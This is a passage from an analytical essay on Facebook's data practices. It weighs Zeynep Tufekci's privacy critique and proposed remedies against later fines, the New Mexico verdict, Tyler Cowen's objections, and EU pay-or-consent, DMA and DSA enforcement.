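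In January 2019 Zuckerberg defended the business model directly in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Facts About Facebook*. He argued that people prefer relevant ads, that they can see and change the interests Facebook assigns them, and that selling their data would harm Facebook's own business. He took the last point as proof that the company had good reason to protect people's information, whereas Tufekci had used the same point in Wired to belittle the promise to do so.

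### Penalties and settlements

Regulators, users and shareholders have since imposed some of the accountability that Tufekci found missing. Several of the amounts below come from *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026), an opinion piece by a long-standing critic of the company, and *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026).

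| Date | Who brought the case | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | ICO | £500,000 | Failure to protect users' data |
| July 2019 | FTC | $5 billion | Breaches of the consent decree |
| July 2019 | SEC | $100 million | Misleading investors about the risk of data misuse |
| 2022 | Facebook users | $725 million | Sharing their data with third parties |
| July 2025 | Meta shareholders | $190 million | Directors' conduct, including the FTC settlement |
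| August 2026 | 46 states and two territories | $459 million | State claims over Cambridge Analytica |
| October 2026 | New Mexico | $25 billion, which Meta says it will appeal | Misleading public statements |

Facebook or its directors settled every case except the last, so the others ended in payments rather than court findings about what the company had done. The FTC's $5 billion penalty was a record, but it equaled only about a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The shareholders alleged that, to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, the board had agreed to pay the FTC billions more than necessary. No court ruled on that allegation because the parties settled after the first day of the trial. According to Kint, an appeal in 2025 also revived the District of Columbia's attempt to hold Zuckerberg personally responsible.

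The $459 million is part of a much larger settlement over harm to children. Kint and Smalley put the total at about $17 billion. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, gives "up to" $18 billion, which suggests that part of the sum is conditional. Cambridge Analytica accounts for less than 3 per cent of either figure. In return, the states gave up any further claims over the affair, including claims based on facts that nobody yet knows. Florida rejected the settlement as too weak, and New Mexico also stayed out and went to trial alone.

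### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico had sued in 2021. After a two-week trial in Santa Fe, the jury found on 25 September 2026 that the company had wilfully broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 43,899,720 times. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that jurors sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions. They found violations in all five categories of statements they considered: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and the investigation it had promised after Cambridge Analytica.

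The number is so large because the jury judged 26 of 29 statements misleading and multiplied them by their potential audience in New Mexico, as Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) explain in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*. This came to about 1.7 million people per statement, in a state with 1.4 million active Facebook users and 2.1 million inhabitants. Meta won on a few points, including its claims about removing harmful content such as false information on COVID-19.

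More than 18.1 million of the violations, about 41 per cent, concerned the promised investigation. In 2018 Facebook had promised to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who had misused data and tell everyone affected. Judge Francis Mathew wrote in his order of 21 October that the company knew at the time that it could not keep these promises, largely because it had kept poor records and had not vetted developers. He called the investigation that followed "willfully ineffective" and attributed this partly to pressure from senior leaders to keep costs down. He also described what Facebook's own people called a "song sheet", which they used to coordinate the public response. Smalley reports that the judge found that Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, oversaw that work, and that Zuckerberg knew of the deception.

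These findings are stronger evidence for the Wired essay's argument than anything in the essay itself. Tufekci had inferred from the earlier apologies that the 2018 promises deserved no trust. A court with access to internal documents has now concluded that Facebook knew one of the most important promises was empty.

State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, or $219 billion in all. New Mexico asked for $35 billion to $40 billion and Meta for no more than $3.45 billion. Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, about $570 per violation, or 45 days of Meta's 2025 revenue. The penalty carries 15 per cent annual interest until Meta pays. The company's shares rose 2 per cent after the announcement, according to Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

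Meta said the same day that it would appeal. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt "to impose a tax on speech", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). At trial, its lawyers had argued that the evidence was outdated, that the state had found only one other data breach in five years, and that it had not proved harm to anyone. The company also maintains that a penalty in the billions would violate its constitutional rights to due process and protection from excessive fines.

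The size of the penalty looks vulnerable on appeal. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the weakest point was counting violations without proof that a given person had seen a statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University asked how many times the same company could dupe the same person. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take two or three years. A higher court could cut the penalty heavily but uphold the finding that Facebook misled people.

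That finding is about what Facebook told the public. Neither the verdict nor the earlier settlements established that the surveillance business model is unlawful. Facebook could have run the same business without facing such a verdict if it had described its practices accurately. The jury also found "unconscionable" trade practices in every category, which under the law means taking grossly unfair advantage of people's lack of knowledge. This came closest to Tufekci's argument about consent, but the jurors were still judging public statements.

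The state's lawyers cited the same 2010 Washington Post article in which Zuckerberg had promised simpler controls, because he also wrote that users controlled how their information was shared and that Facebook would never sell it. Mathew ruled that the promise of control was false, and Hendricks writes that the jury did not believe the promise about selling either. The state went further than Tufekci, who had always accepted that Facebook does not sell people's data. Her account of the business model would have helped the defence on that point.

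## The remedies she proposed and what became of them

Tufekci set out her remedies on 9 April 2018, the day before Zuckerberg apologised to the Senate. Her column in The New York Times, *We Already Know How to Protect Ourselves From Facebook*, proposed four legal rules:

- Companies and political campaigns could collect personal data or target individuals only on an opt-in basis, after a clear and short request.
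- People could see all the data a company held on them, including its guesses about their tastes, medical history and politics.
- Companies could use data only for listed purposes and for a set time, after which it would expire.
- The law would regulate data in aggregate, because a deal that makes sense to each person can harm the public when enough people accept it.

She illustrated the fourth rule with health data. Someone might sensibly sell theirs for a small payment, but a company with health data on a billion people could threaten individuals in ways they could not have foreseen. She did not explain how, but Kogan's method suggests one way. A company could train software on volunteers' health records and then use it on people who had refused to sell theirs.

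In the column, Tufekci also suggested that companies give people's data back in an "interoperable" format, so that users could take it to a competitor. In Wired three days earlier, she had asked for an ombudsman's office inside Facebook "with real teeth and power" and for independent researchers to have secure access to the company's data. In *Yes, Big Platforms Could Change Their Business Models* (2018), published in Wired that December, she wanted a debate about banning some practices outright.

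The first rule fits badly with her March column, in which she argued that nobody can give fully informed consent to this kind of collection, because nobody knows what software will later infer. A clearer request doesn't solve that. The second rule helps a little, but people would see the inferences only after they had agreed. The third and fourth rules matter more because they would bind a company whatever its users had agreed to. For instance, next year's software couldn't draw inferences from data that had already expired. Tufekci seems to have seen the problem, since she warned under the fourth rule that companies "can and will persuade people to part with their data".

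### Cowen's objections

The economist Tyler Cowen went through her proposed rules one at a time in *Zeynep Tufekci's Facebook solution*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and called her column "overly confident and under-argued".

He wrote that nobody opposes clear and transparent consent, but that wishing for simple rules does not produce them. He thought the United States might do reasonably well to adopt some version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law due to take effect that May, but he doubted that anyone would find it clear. He was largely right about the difficulty. Meta has revised its European consent screens three times since 2023, and consumer groups still dispute them. Some of the blame belongs to Meta, however, because it has a strong interest in getting users to consent.

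Cowen objected to the second rule on the grounds that often nobody understands a computational inference, so a company could not disclose it. He also asked whether the aim was to inform people or to deter Facebook from holding the data. In his first objection, he confuses an inference with the method behind it. Facebook can tell a man that it has classed him as conservative without explaining how its software reached that result. But the objection is stronger for lookalike audiences, where the software may compare people by long strings of numbers that don't match any trait anyone could name.

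Cowen complained that the third rule used the word "must" in place of an argument, and that demands for companies to list their purposes had produced the long consent forms nobody reads. The rule would lead to such forms if users had to approve every purpose. A legal limit on purposes and storage times requires no form, but it achieves little if a company can list a purpose as broad as "personalising your experience".

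Against the fourth rule he argued that Tufekci had named no actual harm, that people have a constitutional right to type personal information into a box, and that a government which had lost its own employees' records to hackers was a poor guardian of privacy. The first point is fair. The second doesn't address her proposal, because she wanted to restrict what companies do with the information, not what people type. He could have made a stronger free speech argument by citing the Supreme Court's 2011 decision to strike down, on those grounds, a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records and their use in marketing. On the third point, a regulator can limit a company's data without keeping a copy of it.

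More broadly, Cowen thought most Americans don't value their privacy very much. A change Apple made in 2021 was a better test of this than an opinion poll. Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission, in one short prompt, before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. So many people refused that Facebook expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. People who won't pay for privacy or spend an evening changing their settings may still choose it when doing so takes one tap.

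### Whether rules protect the largest companies

Cowen also asked whether regulation would entrench big incumbents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that shared much of Tufekci's diagnosis, had the same worry. After the hearings, it warned in *Facebook and the Blustery Week* that Facebook could afford to comply with anything Congress demanded, while start-ups might not be able to.

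Tufekci conceded in her column that giants like Facebook "would be in the best position to adapt". Research by the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg supports this. They found that after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. The sites dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated.

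She proposed restoring competition by making data portable. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, Privacy* argues that more competition could make privacy worse, because when profits depend on surveillance, a company that refuses to track people falls behind its rivals. It cites an estimate by the British competition authority that businesses earn about 70 per cent less if they give up behavioural advertising while their competitors keep it. Data portability therefore needs to be combined with limits on tracking that apply to every company. Otherwise, users will be able to switch companies but will still be tracked.

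The same estimate can be used to test the fear that such limits would destroy Facebook. If Meta lost 70 per cent of its 2025 advertising revenue, it would still have about $59 billion, more than its total revenue in 2018. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate is not about Meta and the company's costs have grown greatly since then. The loss might also be smaller if no competitor could offer advertisers anything better.

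In her December essay, Tufekci instead pointed out that governments had made manufacturers take lead out of paint and build safer cars, and that both industries survived. These examples are a good reply to anyone who thinks a business model cannot be changed. They do not answer Cowen's demand for an example of harm, because the harm in those cases could be measured in children's blood lead levels and road deaths. They also do not address entrenchment, since car making remained a business for very large companies.

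### Paying for Facebook

Tufekci had proposed a different remedy in her June 2015 New York Times column, *Mark Zuckerberg, Let Me Pay for Facebook*. She wanted to pay for the site and be "a customer, not a product". Her main source was Ethan Zuckerman, who had helped found the early website Tripod and invent the pop-up advertisement, and who regretted both the pop-up and the business model. He calculated that Facebook made about 20 cents of profit a month per user, though the average user spent 20 hours a month on it. Tufekci concluded that online advertisements are nearly worthless unless they are closely targeted, and that only a company with hundreds of millions of users can support itself with them. She offered to pay more than 20 cents a month, through tiny automatic payments up to a set limit, and thought that paying users could subsidise access in poorer countries.

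She wrote that if a quarter of Facebook's 1.5 billion users paid $1 a month, the company would receive "more than $4 billion per year". This is correct, since 375 million people paying $12 a year would bring in $4.5 billion.

The right benchmark is revenue rather than profit, though, because when a user stops seeing advertisements, Facebook loses all the revenue from them and still has to pay for servers and staff. Its revenue in 2015 was $17.9 billion, or almost exactly $1 per user per month. Her dollar would therefore have replaced the revenue from an average user, while 20 cents would have fallen far short. The people most willing to pay probably bring in more than the average, because many of them live in rich countries, where advertisers pay much more to reach them.

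Buying out the advertisers would cost far more today. In 2025, Meta's revenue was a little under $5 a month, and its profit about $1.40, for each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who use at least one of its apps daily. The comparison with 2015 is loose because the older figures count monthly users of Facebook alone. In the last quarter of 2023, the final one for which Meta published regional figures, it took in nearly $8 a month per Facebook user in Europe and about $23 in the United States and Canada.

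Europeans have been able to pay for Facebook without advertisements since November 2023. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web at first, and €5.99 after Meta cut the price a year later. Even the lower price is about six times what Tufekci suggested. She wanted payment to stop Facebook from tracking her, but Meta promises subscribers only that it will not use their information for advertisements.

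In September 2026 Meta launched Meta One, a paid subscription that bundles extra features with AI tools. Telecompaper's *Meta updates social media subscription offers with new One, professional plans* lists the two main plans at $7.99 and $19.99 a month, and Bell (2026), in *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*, puts the full range at $2.99 to $499. The service had already reached 15 million subscriptions and trials, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Meta rolls out paid AI subscriptions across its social apps*. So some people will pay Meta, but 15 million is less than half of one per cent of its daily users, and they are paying for features rather than privacy.

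In December 2018, Tufekci gave the example of WhatsApp, which had charged its users $1 a year. WhatsApp shows that a fee can support a popular service that is cheap to run. The New York Review of Books notes that it had only 55 employees when Facebook bought it for $22 billion. It also did not have to rank or police a public feed. The fee did not last because, even with a billion users paying $1 a year, Facebook would have needed 22 years to earn back the purchase price.

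Costs matter even to critics who share her view of Facebook. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over ads in ChatGPT, and wrote in The New York Times that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. She still accepted that AI models are expensive to run and that advertising brings in money, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

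Her 2015 proposal also conflicts with the first rule she proposed in 2018. If people must be free to refuse tracking, a fee for refusing looks like a penalty, and it is hardest on people with the least money. European regulators have spent three years on this problem.

### Pay or consent in Europe

The GDPR took effect six weeks after Tufekci's column and resembles her first three rules. Companies need a legal basis such as consent, must collect no more data than they need for a stated purpose and may not keep it indefinitely. People can also demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. A February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice offers a workable reply to Cowen's second objection. An Austrian woman had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check, and the court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software had used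 her data, though not necessarily to the algorithm.

For five years, however, the law did not lead to opt-in advertising on Facebook. The company first argued that personalised advertisements were part of its contract with users, and later that it had a legitimate interest in showing them. Regulators and the Court of Justice rejected those arguments in 2023. The court accepted that people who refused might have to pay an appropriate fee for an equivalent service, and in November 2023 Meta introduced its pay or consent offer.

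The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest technology companies, sets a stricter test. A company must get consent before it combines personal data from different services, and it must offer those who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. On 23 April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta's offer failed this test and fined the company €200 million, as SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports. The fine could have been as high as 10 per cent of Meta's worldwide turnover. Euronews (2026) puts Meta's 2024 revenue at €150 billion, so the fine was about half a day's revenue. Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in July 2025, according to *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'*.

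Meta added a free version with less personalised advertisements in November 2024, but users could reach it only after choosing advertisements over payment. Many probably never reached it, because a screen after that first choice told them they were "all set". After further pressure, Meta promised to present the choice properly from January 2026. The European Commission welcomed this in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) as the first effective choice of its kind on Meta's social networks.

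The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which had filed complaints against the earlier versions, tested the new screens that January. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) credits Meta with removing the "all set" screen but concludes that most of the problems remain. The first screen still offers only payment or advertisements. The less personalised version comes later, with a warning that "ad breaks" may interrupt browsing, and full personalisation is probably already selected for most people. An interrupted service is hard to call equivalent, even if, as Meta could argue, the breaks make up some of the revenue lost by showing less targeted advertisements.

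BEUC also makes a legal argument close to the one in Tufekci's March column. It says that users cannot understand what they are agreeing to, because Meta never tells them how it tracks them in the background, and that consent cannot make excessive data processing lawful. The Court of Justice has ruled that Meta may not use personal data for advertising without limits on the type of data and how long it is kept. This broadly matches Tufekci's third rule, although the court did not specify the limits.

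Under EU law, political campaigns now face a rule very similar to her first. Since October 2025, they have been allowed to use personal data to target online advertisements only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use in political advertising. Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

Portability has made less progress. Europeans have the right to download the data they have given Facebook, but not Facebook's inferences about them, and people who switch to another service cannot take their friends with them. The DMA requires WhatsApp, but not Facebook itself, to exchange messages with rival services that request it. Meta began offering this in Europe in November 2025 with two small apps.

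### Aggregate harm, researchers and the ombudsman

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to Tufekci's fourth rule, though no law regulates large stores of data in quite the way she proposed. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. It also bans platforms from showing children advertisements based on profiling, or showing anyone advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data such as health or religion.

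In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were addictive by design, partly because of their personalised recommendations, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports. On 3 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it also preliminarily found that millions of scam advertisements had been seen billions of times in the EU, and that Meta had not properly assessed the danger or learned from four years of its own risk reports. Meta can still contest both findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its annual turnover. These cases address what happens on the platform, but Tufekci also feared what a company might do with the data it had stored.

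The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request internal data for studies of such risks, and since October 2025 they have had a formal procedure for doing so. That same month, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta made even public data too hard for researchers to obtain. In August 2024, Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow the spread of public posts. Companies can settle DSA cases by changing their practices. Meta settled a case about illegal content in November 2026 by agreeing to let users report such content in two clicks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*.

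Meta's Oversight Board, which issued its first decisions in January 2021, resembles the ombudsman Tufekci wanted but has no power over what data the company collects. It can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but Meta may ignore its advice on wider policy. The 2019 settlement with the FTC came closer to what she wanted, because it made Facebook set up a privacy committee of independent directors whom Zuckerberg could not dismiss on his own.

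Congress considered broad privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither, and the United States still had no general federal privacy law at the end of 2025. About 20 states had passed their own by then. Most of these laws let companies use ordinary personal data for targeted advertising until the person opts out, whereas Tufekci had asked for an opt-in rule.
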